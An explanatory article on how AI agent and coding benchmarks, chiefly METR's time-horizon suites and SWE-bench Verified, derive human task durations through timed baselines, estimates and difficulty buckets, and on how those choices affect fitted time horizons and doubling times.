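# How agent and coding benchmarks measure the time a task takes a human, and whether the results can be compared

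## How a human duration becomes a time horizon

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. A coding benchmark consists of programming tasks, which can be as small as writing a single function or as large as those in SWE-bench Verified, where an AI system has to resolve a reported issue in a big open-source project such as django or matplotlib. An agent benchmark tests whether a system can act over many steps. A language model runs inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it issue commands, see the results and choose the next command. The two kinds overlap, because repairing a large codebase almost always takes more than one step. The usual result of either is the percentage of tasks that the system solved.

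That percentage depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on several sets of tasks, or task suites. GPT-3 solved 65% of a suite of one-step software decisions and none of HCAST, a suite of programming, machine learning and security problems that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved all of the first suite and 58% of HCAST. GPT-4 Turbo also solved all of the first suite, so scores on that suite don't show any difference between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and HCAST scores don't distinguish GPT-3 from a system that does nothing.

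David Rein, a researcher at the non-profit METR, said in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview podcast, that the tasks in an ordinary benchmark tend to come from one domain or be of similar difficulty. Models therefore start near the bottom and climb to the top, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress. To follow progress over many years, people had to compare different benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues add that some benchmark makers pick tasks because current models fail them, which biases any comparison with humans.

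In March 2025, METR proposed putting all the tasks on one scale, the time a person needs. Each task is labelled with this duration, called its human time annotation. An AI system's time horizon is the human duration of the tasks at which its success rate is 50%. A reader who has never looked at the tasks can interpret "two hours of a programmer's work", but not a score of 58%. Richard Ngo had suggested something similar in 2023, and Kwa and colleagues turned it into a measurement. On 170 tasks, they found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The longest horizon among released models had doubled about every 207 days (the doubling time).

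By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then available. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

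### The curve behind the number

To find a horizon, researchers run an AI system several times on every task, record each run as a success or a failure, and fit a curve to the results. With logarithms to base 2, the form that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use, the model amounts to this:

probability of success = logistic(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

In the formula, t is the task's human duration and h is the time horizon. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability and gives one half when x is zero. When a task is as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, as the definition requires.

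The remaining symbol, β, is the slope, which measures how much the system's log-odds of success fall each time the human duration doubles. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for METR's own tasks, so each doubling divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

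Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the expression inside the logistic function is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which gives a success rate of about 77%. A 4-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the expression is −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' observation that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

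Only the ratio of h to t matters in the formula. If every annotation in a suite were twice as long, every fitted horizon would also double, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects short tasks more than long ones, or the reverse, can change the doubling time because it stretches or compresses the scale used to measure the models' progress.

The model is closely related to item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR fixes the difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the human duration and fits only h and β, so the horizon is in minutes rather than abstract ability points. But errors in the human durations cause errors in the horizon, and the method only works where human time predicts difficulty for AI.

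A time horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often take it for the time an AI system spends working. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours. Under Nguyen and Fithian's definition, the success rate is an average over all tasks of a given human duration in a particular population of tasks, so a 50% rate doesn't mean an even chance on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because the average depends on the population of tasks, the horizon may change if that population changes.

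The definition of a single task also matters. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. It wants work that people cannot easily split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

### What "one hour" leaves open

Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for any measure of this kind includes whether the annotation has an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks. They assume that it does and move on to other questions. But a label of "one hour" is incomplete unless it specifies who took the hour and what happened during it.

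A human duration comes from timing a real person or estimating how long an imagined one would take. METR times baseliners, hired professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR based its durations for the AIME, a 15-question American mathematics contest, on a person who scores about 10, and it notes that a top scorer would have given shorter times.

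How well a person knows the codebase can affect how long a task takes more than their skill does. METR compared its own repository maintainers with contractors who were new to the project. On issues from an internal repository, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Both are valid measurements of the same task, but the formula for the system with the 60-minute horizon predicts a 90% success rate from the maintainer's time and 44% from the contractor's. On this small set of issues, the AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises reading its two-hour tasks as ones that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

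Benchmarks also differ in which tools people could use. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), annotators could use a search engine or a code editor, depending on the task, but no language model. METR likewise discarded HCAST attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. But in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR also uses, the human participants had access to AI tools.

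Benchmarks also differ in when they count a task as finished. On HCAST, a person works until reaching a target score, and the result is the time taken. RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours to score as high as possible. The task's duration is fixed at eight hours, and an AI system must reach the average score of people who worked between seven and nine hours. On METR's internal issues, maintainers judged whether they could merge the code into the project, which is a stricter standard than passing an automatic test.

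Finally, the recorded duration may be working time or calendar time. A developer who starts on a bug on Monday and commits the fix on Thursday may have worked on it for only two hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month of human work as 167 hours, whereas a calendar month has about 730. The calendar figure is 4.4 times as large, a difference of slightly more than two doublings, which corresponds to more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 207 days.

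The confusion is most likely when the duration is a proxy, a quantity recorded for another purpose, such as the dates in a commit history. Activity logs come closer to working time. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark of document work in Google's office programs. It takes its times from edit events that Google Drive records about every three minutes. These times come to roughly three hours per task.

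### Combining several attempts

When several people attempt the same task, their times have to be combined into one number. Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean of the successful baselines (timed human attempts). The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so 20 and 80 minutes give 40, where the ordinary average gives 50. It suits the data because human times on a task are roughly log-normal, with a few people taking much longer than the rest, and the geometric mean gives those few less weight. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts model performance better than the ordinary average does. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* collects at least three completion times per task from its annotators, drops wrong answers and outliers, and takes the ordinary average of the rest.

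None of this helps when a task has too few successful attempts to combine. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says these estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

Both kinds of average exclude failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues left them out partly because plotting a proper curve of human success against time would take many more attempts per task. They also thought that many of the failures were weak evidence of difficulty. Some contractors lacked the expertise, others seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early to try a task with higher expected earnings. They concede that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half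 the attempts succeed.

The alternative is a success correction, which lengthens a task's duration to account for failed attempts. METR used one in its later comparison of domains, defining the corrected duration as the expected human time spent if one person after another tries the task until somebody succeeds. If a fraction p of people succeed, an average of (1 − p)/p people fail before the first success, so the expected time is

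mean success time + ((1 − p)/p) × mean failure time

Suppose every attempt at a task lasts 30 minutes and half of them succeed. The geometric mean of the successful runs is 30 minutes, and the success correction raises it to 30 + 1 × 30 = 60 minutes, which is one doubling on the horizon scale. If the people who fail give up after 5 minutes instead, the corrected figure is only 35 minutes. The correction therefore depends on how long people persist before they fail, which a pay scheme can change without changing the task.

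METR applied the correction to AIME, the mathematics benchmark MATH, and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. People succeeded on OSWorld 72% of the time, so METR multiplied every duration there by 1.38. It did not apply the correction to its own software tasks, and says this may bias the horizons for those tasks downwards compared with the other domains.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which is roughly what the formula implies for an error that lengthens most tasks by similar factors.

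### Where the durations come from

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks that report durations use figures obtained in other ways. Some researchers try to avoid new human timing altogether. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, estimates task difficulty from the performance of AI models, calibrates that scale against known human times, and uses it to predict durations for new benchmarks.

| Kind of source | Benchmark or method | What serves as the human duration |
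|---|---|---|
| Timed attempts by hired people | HCAST | Geometric mean of successful attempts |
| Annotators' estimates in difficulty buckets (ranges of time) | SWE-bench Verified | One of four ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours |
| Experts' time annotations | GPQA Diamond, science questions | Mean of two experts' times |
| Contest time limit | AIME | An estimated share of the 180 minutes allowed |
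| Rule of thumb | LiveCodeBench, competitive programming | About 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| Recorded demonstration | OSWorld | Length of the demonstration |
| Length of the material | Video-MME, questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Activity log | KNOWS | Time derived from logged edits |
| Statistical prediction | BRIDGE | Duration predicted from AI models' performance |

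## Timing hired people as they attempt the tasks

METR prefers to measure how long a task takes by timing a person doing it. Most of these timings belong to HCAST, which Rein and colleagues built in 2025. They collected 563 baselines for its 189 tasks, totaling more than 1,500 hours of work. For the first time-horizon estimates, Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, the seven research problems of RE-Bench, and 66 one-step tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people between 1 and 30 seconds.

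### The people and their tools

METR contracts people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who attempt software tasks have more experience than the others. METR tries to match people with tasks in their field, though Kwa and colleagues doubt the match is always good. Kwa and colleagues also think the group is much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the durations shorter than an average engineer's. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still.

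A baseliner receives the same task as the AI system: instructions, any files needed to start, and a field for the solution. One HCAST task, which takes about 56 minutes, is to work out from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a Python script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor. People and AI systems can do every HCAST task by typing commands, and a program scores the result.

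The baseliners also work on the same platform as the AI systems, an open-source program called Vivaria, and METR generally gives both the same tools. Otherwise, the human times could be for an easier or harder job than the one the AI systems face. METR records the baseliners' screens and audio, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating.

The conditions for humans and AIs have matched slightly less closely since January 2026, when METR moved its AI runs from Vivaria, the platform used for the original HCAST baselines, to Inspect. The change probably matters little. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced it, reports results for five models that attempted the original tasks on both platforms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on Vivaria and 59 on Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 289 and 270. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on Vivaria.

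### Working for a bonus

METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as possible and pays one bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other baseliners. Somebody doing the same job on an ordinary working day might well take longer than the recorded time.

The pay also affects who finishes a task. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues expected the baseliners to have a time horizon of about eight hours when fitted with the same curve as an AI system. The result was about 1.5 hours. They think this is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early. They may be right, but the recordings aren't enough to determine how many people gave up for the money and how many were stuck.

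### When the clock starts and stops

HCAST's timings include the time the baseliner spends reading the instructions and working out how to submit a solution. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that this often took between a quarter and three quarters of the total time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. The baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port.

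Reading takes up a much larger share of the measured time on short tasks than on long ones. A ten-minute duration may include only five minutes of work on the problem itself, while the same few minutes of reading make almost no difference to an eight-hour task.

METR timed its own employees on SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because Vivaria adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead to every attempt and some SWAA tasks take less than two seconds. A typical task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The timer started after the employees had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer, so it measured only the time they spent reading and answering the question.

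METR collected four baselines for each multiple-choice task and allowed only one choice, to prevent guessing. For tasks that involved completing a word of code or doing arithmetic, it collected three baselines and let people keep trying until they were right or chose to skip. The task writers had drafted 71 tasks without running any AI model on them. They dropped the ones that more than one baseliner failed, which left 66.

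Below about one minute on METR's scale, employees answered questions with almost no overhead, while above it, contractors did small projects and their times included finding their way around. So although a one-minute HCAST task is nominally twice as long as a 30-second SWAA task, the two durations don't measure quite the same thing.

RE-Bench doesn't measure finishing times because its problems have no definite end. One problem is to write fast graphics-processor code for computing running totals, and another is to repair a language model whose internal word representations have been scrambled. A person can always make the code a little faster or the model a little better, so METR set the time at eight hours and measured the score.

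All seven RE-Bench problems have the same duration, and their difficulty lies in the score an AI system has to reach. If METR had given people 16 hours, the same problems would presumably have become 16-hour tasks with a higher required score. The required score is the average of the human scores, so if those are spread evenly around it, about half of the people would fall short. On HCAST, by contrast, the duration comes only from people who reached the target. Kwa and colleagues point out that access to AI tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench, which would make the test harder for AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the required score in 4% of runs and o3 in 40%.

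### How much a few attempts can tell

Nguyen and Fithian say a task typically gets about four attempts. On SWAA, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the HCAST tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. The formula used to average the successful times also matters, since METR estimates in its note that their ordinary average would be about 25% longer than their geometric mean.

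ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that an error as large as the usual spread between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that spread is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, a duration based on one successful attempt is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3. With four successes, the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.5, so a one-hour task could easily get a duration of 40 or 90 minutes.

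METR's published confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. METR repeatedly resamples the tasks, the families of similar tasks and the AI runs, but treats each human duration as exact. This omission has a fairly small effect if the errors vary at random from task to task. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals became only 14% wider. Errors in the same direction are more serious, and they are most likely among the long tasks.

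### Running out of measurements

METR's January 2026 update enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15, and changed the human duration of 26 others. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with a measured human time fell from 6 to 5.

| | Original suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
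| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks with an estimated duration | 21 | about 66 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with a measured time | 6 | 5 |

The figure of 66 comes from Nguyen and Fithian's count that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate. Subtracting the 26 long tasks without measurements leaves about 40 estimates among the 197 shorter tasks. So roughly a fifth of the durations below eight hours are estimates, compared with more than four fifths of those above.

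The larger suite narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR attributes this to the additional tasks, particularly the long ones. But most of the long tasks have estimated durations, and the intervals don't account for error in those estimates, so part of the gain in precision may be illusory.

Few long tasks have measured human times, partly because METR paid for at most eight hours per task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the eight-hour limit as a reason to distrust the baselines, because it removes the slowest people from the average.

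An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that people's times vary by a factor of 2.3, as above, and that everybody has to stop after eight hours:

- If the median person needs 4 hours, about 80% finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 3 hours.
- If the median person needs 8 hours, half finish, and the mean is 4.1 hours.
- If the median person needs 16 hours, only a fifth finish, and the mean is 5 hours.

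The longest of these tasks is four times as long as the shortest, but its recorded duration would be only 1.7 times as long. METR avoids the largest errors by using an estimate instead when too few people succeed. But it can still use the measured time for a task that half the baseliners finish, and in the example that time is about half the task's actual length.

Survival analysis, a statistical method common in medicine, could use the unfinished attempts. It would treat a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. According to METR's note, this would lengthen the measured durations.

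Where baselines were missing, METR based its estimates partly on real attempts. It had a person complete every task in the original suite at least once to make sure that it was possible. Many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so METR left their times out of the baselines and used them, together with the measured times of similar tasks, to estimate the missing durations. But a single tester's time is weak evidence when people differ by a factor of two, and a staff member may know more about METR's tasks than a contractor does.

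METR's note also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much AI progress accelerated in 2025.

More baselines would help, but the note calls both building tasks and baselining them "super expensive". It gives no price per baseline, but a rough estimate is possible using the $143.61 an hour at which Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time when they compare the costs of humans and AI. They base that rate on the salary of a Google engineer. At that rate, one eight-hour attempt would cost about $1,150. If half of the attempts fail after the full eight hours, getting three successes would take six attempts and cost about $6,900. A single attempt at a task of one working month, or 167 hours, would cost about $24,000. These sums are illustrations, not what METR paid, but they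 help explain why nobody has timed hundreds of people on month-long tasks.

METR's November 2026 update added a set of longer tasks called TH2. Kinniment and colleagues discuss the tasks' durations in an appendix titled "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", which suggests that METR still uses estimates alongside timed attempts. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the durations in general as the times that human testers took, but calls those for the new tasks "estimated". Many of the longest durations are probably estimates again. Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, so two people may reasonably disagree about when they are finished. Timing people on these tasks would require either a fixed standard for completion, as on HCAST, or a fixed time limit, as on RE-Bench.

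### A stopwatch and three correct answers

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* introduced HST-Bench, a benchmark of 753 search and coding tasks that take people up to an hour. These tasks are much shorter, which makes more careful repetition practical. The paid annotators, who have degrees in computer science or a related field, work independently and time themselves, whereas METR's baseliners work on a platform that records them.

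Under the written guidelines, annotators read the question carefully before starting the stopwatch. For a coding task, they also copy the function's header and a test into a Python program before starting the clock, so the time covers only writing and running the code. For a search task, they stop the clock when they find the answer, before typing it. The guidelines list a time of four seconds for one example, which asks for Miley Cyrus's occupation. Annotators may not use language models, except that they may read an answer from the AI-generated summary above the search results.

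Like METR, HST-Bench's makers ask for the fastest time a person can manage, but they exclude the time spent reading instructions, which METR includes. A 10-minute HST-Bench task can therefore involve about as much work as a 20-minute HCAST task on which the baseliner spent half the time reading instructions.

Each newly timed task needs at least three correct solutions. Before averaging, the makers remove any time more than two standard deviations from the task's mean and collect replacements if necessary. This filter can't remove anything from a set of five or fewer times, because no number in a set that small can be more than two standard deviations from the set's own mean. With times of 5, 6 and 60 minutes, for example, all three remain and the average is almost 24 minutes, while the geometric mean would be about 12.

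The annotators nevertheless agreed well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.86. This statistic compares the differences between people on the same task with the differences one would expect if the times were shuffled among all the tasks:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.86 means the annotators disagreed only 14% as much as they would have by chance, so they clearly agreed on which tasks were long and which were short.

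They could have done so and still differed considerably on each task. HST-Bench's times range from a few seconds to an hour, nearly three orders of magnitude, so the disagreement expected by chance is very large. If tasks were spread evenly over three orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, and people's times on any one task varied by a factor of 2.3, α computed on the logarithms would be about 0.85. If the same people attempted only tasks between 8 and 32 hours, with the same variation in their times, α would drop to about 0.19. Their times on each task would be just as consistent, but the tasks would vary less in length than people's times vary on a single task.

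It is harder to say whether the spread itself grows on longer tasks. A long task has many steps, and a person's good and bad luck across them should partly cancel out, which would make long durations relatively more consistent. But a fast programmer tends to be fast at every step, which doesn't cancel out, and one wrong decision early in a project can add a whole day. Short questions with a single correct answer offer few opportunities for such a mistake.

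More participants also drop out of long tasks. HST-Bench computes α only from correct solutions. If a benchmark of day-long tasks did the same, its α might reflect close agreement between the times of two people who succeeded and exclude three who gave up.

Even within HST-Bench, new measurements become rarer as the tasks get longer. The longest coding group, at 12.5 to 60 minutes, consists of 79 problems from the hardest level of LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. Timing them all would have cost too much, so the makers used published human times and timed people on a random sample of eight as a check. All eight times fell within the published ranges. The other tasks in this range are 32 chemistry and biology questions, which the annotators did time. More than two thirds of the tasks longer than 12.5 minutes therefore rely on published times. METR's measurements become scarce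 at eight hours, also because of cost.

### People and tasks that the method leaves out

A timed attempt is direct evidence of working time, because someone did the work with known tools and instructions, and an independent check confirmed the result. If the attempt was recorded, researchers can also review how the person spent the time, which they can't do with an estimate. Kwa and colleagues discovered from recordings that people spent part of their time reading instructions.

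However, this evidence is about people new to a project, and METR's repository maintainers were much faster than its contractors. Hiring better contractors wouldn't solve this, because they would also be new to the project. A contractor could spend several weeks learning the project before being timed, but METR would have to pay for those weeks and decide whether to count them in the task's time.

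If nobody finishes a task, timing the attempts shows only that the task takes longer than the people were willing or able to work. METR requires that at least one person complete each task, which keeps impossible tasks out of the suite but also excludes possible ones that are too hard for the people METR can find.

The cost of timing people has also influenced the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues write that a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of their tasks, partly because baselines for tasks where it does would cost more to collect. In much real work, one error can ruin days of effort. The tasks are also self-contained, and none involves working with another person, although most month-long projects do. METR writes in its note that the current tasks can't settle whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager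 or somebody who does the whole job alone, because none of the tasks involves talking to a manager.

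## Annotators' estimates and difficulty buckets

Asking people how long a task would take costs far less than timing them while they do it. Annotators can also estimate the time for any kind of worker, including one who already knows the project. SWE-bench Verified has the best-known estimates of this kind. METR used them to check whether its trend in time horizons also appeared on tasks it hadn't made or timed.

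### One question near the end of a form

The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, that the project's developers have since resolved. An AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the developers' fix. After the system changes the code, a program runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass. The system doesn't see any of these tests.

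OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tasks were difficult or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers judging each task. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects the tasks came from, but they had time to get to know each codebase.

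The developers' main job was to judge whether the issue was clear and whether the tests would accept any reasonable solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks because of such problems and selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

Annotators following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* estimated how long the work would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The estimate covered understanding the issue, working out a solution and writing the code. Annotators chose one of four time ranges, or difficulty buckets, each with an example, and had to explain their choice.

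| Bucket | OpenAI's example | Share of the 1,699 tasks | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some simple checks to a function | 24.5% | 194 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that takes a little thought | 53.3% | 261 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% | 42 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs research and over 100 changed lines | 2.8% | 3 |

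The shares in the table come from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a paper about a related benchmark with images, and the task counts come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of test results. About 39% of the selected tasks are in the lowest bucket and 52% in the next. OpenAI counts 196 tasks under 15 minutes, while Vals AI counts 194. Both count 45 tasks above one hour, so the difference must be at the 15-minute boundary. Neither explains it, but two tasks out of 500 hardly affect a time horizon.

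*SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on generating programming tasks for AI agents, explains how to combine three annotators' answers into one label. The label is the bucket that most annotators chose, or the median if all three chose different ones. This is the same as always taking the median, because a bucket that two of the three choose is also the middle answer. If the answers are "under 15 minutes", "15 minutes to 1 hour" and "over 4 hours", the task goes into the 15-minute to 1-hour bucket, even though one annotator expected it to take over 4 hours.

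For quality, OpenAI instead took the most severe of the three judgments. A single developer could therefore remove a task from the benchmark but couldn't move it into a longer bucket.

The quality check removed most of the long tasks. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were labeled as taking more than an hour, and OpenAI wanted to keep as many of these as possible. Only 45 of them (about 12%) are in SWE-bench Verified, whereas about 32% of all tasks passed the check. Long issues are presumably harder to describe completely and to test fairly. SWE-bench Verified therefore contains very little information about tasks longer than an hour, and almost none about tasks longer than four hours.

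### Estimating with the solution in view

Before estimating how long a task would take, the annotators studied the gold patch, which is the code that originally fixed the problem. This helped them judge how much code an engineer would have to write, but it probably made it harder to judge how long the engineer would spend looking for the fault. A one-line repair can look like a five-minute job to somebody who has just seen the line, even if finding it took an afternoon.

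OpenAI also told annotators to assume that any ambiguity about what the issue required had already been resolved. It notes that the estimates are for an engineer who finds the solution, and that it expects a typical engineer to fail on some tasks. The labels therefore leave out failed attempts, as METR's averages of successful baselines do, although researchers who run baselines know how many people failed.

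*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that the estimates correlate well with the size of the gold patch. Patches change an average of 5 lines in the lowest bucket, 14 in the 15-minute to 1-hour bucket, and 50 in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. This correlation is weaker support for the labels than it may seem, because the annotators saw the patches and OpenAI's examples describe the buckets partly by the size of the change. Annotators who judged only the length of the patch would have produced much the same correlation.

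There is better evidence that the labels put tasks in roughly the right order. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks labeled under 15 minutes, 65% of those labeled 15 minutes to an hour, and 26% of those labeled one to four hours. Annotators clearly identified something that makes tasks harder for AI systems, but these results don't show whether a typical task in the lowest bucket takes an engineer 4 minutes or 30.

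### How far annotators agree

OpenAI published the individual annotations, so other researchers can calculate how much the annotators agreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) does this for the two main questions about quality. It reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.41 for whether the tests were fair, and gives two different values, 0.24 and 0.21, for whether the issue was clear. All of these are well below about two thirds, which the paper treats as the minimum for reliable labels. It does not analyze the answers about time, because they had no effect on which tasks passed.

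Low agreement on quality doesn't necessarily mean low agreement on time. For *SWE-bench Multimodal*, three annotators sorted 100 tasks into the same four buckets and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. This statistic compares how often annotators choose the same category with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The paper puts 13% of these tasks in the lowest bucket, 43% in the next, 38% in the 1-to-4-hour bucket and 6% in the highest. Two annotators choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 35% of the time, so a kappa of 0.78 means the paper's annotators agreed about 86% of the time.

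Agreement on SWE-bench Verified may have been lower, because 93 people can't develop a shared idea of what "an hour" means as easily as three people working on one small set of tasks. Even high agreement wouldn't rule out a shared error. The annotators for *SWE-bench Multimodal* also saw the gold patch, which may have made repairs look quick to all of them.

### Turning a bucket into minutes

Researchers need a single duration for each task to fit a time horizon, so Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each bucket's two limits, which is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For 15 minutes to 1 hour, this gives √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes. For 1 to 4 hours, it gives 2 hours.

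The highest bucket has no upper limit, so Kwa and colleagues set one at 16 hours, which gives the tasks in it a duration of 8 hours. This choice makes little difference because the bucket has only three tasks.

The lowest bucket, for tasks under 15 minutes, contains 39% of the tasks and has no useful lower limit. A floor of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Kwa and colleagues used 3.9 minutes, which implies a floor of one minute. A floor of five minutes would give about 8.7 minutes. Annotators did not say which floor was closer to what they had in mind.

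To see how this choice affects the doubling time, suppose that one model solves half of the tasks in the lowest bucket, and that another, released a year later, solves half of the tasks in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. Each model's horizon would be close to the duration assigned to its bucket. If the lowest bucket is assigned 3.9 minutes, the horizon grows from 3.9 to 120 minutes in a year and doubles every 74 days. If it is assigned 8.7 minutes, the same scores give a doubling time of 96 days.

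The conversion also reduces 500 tasks to four durations. A task that would take 16 minutes and one that would take 55 both count as 30. Such errors mostly cancel out if tasks are spread evenly across a bucket on the logarithmic scale. But if most of the tasks in the lowest bucket would take 10 to 15 minutes, the errors don't cancel out, because a duration of 3.9 minutes is too short for nearly all of them.

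### A trend twice as steep

Kwa and colleagues used these durations to fit time horizons for six models. They found that the horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
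| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew by a factor of 6 on METR's tasks and 62 on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the difference comes from the weaker models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 1106 have horizons of about a minute on SWE-bench Verified, where the shortest duration in the data is 3.9 minutes. These horizons come from extending the fitted curve below that duration, so they depend heavily on the value chosen for the lowest bucket.

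Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason for the steeper trend is that annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks would take METR's contractors. That would make the horizons of weak models too short but barely change those of stronger models, so growth would look faster than it was.

Differences between scaffolds may also have contributed. METR ran the models on its own tasks, mostly with the same scaffold, but took its SWE-bench Verified results from the benchmark's public collection. Scaffolds make a big difference to scores on this kind of task. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of the original tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. If the newer models in the public collection had better scaffolds, some of the apparent growth in their horizons came from the scaffolds.

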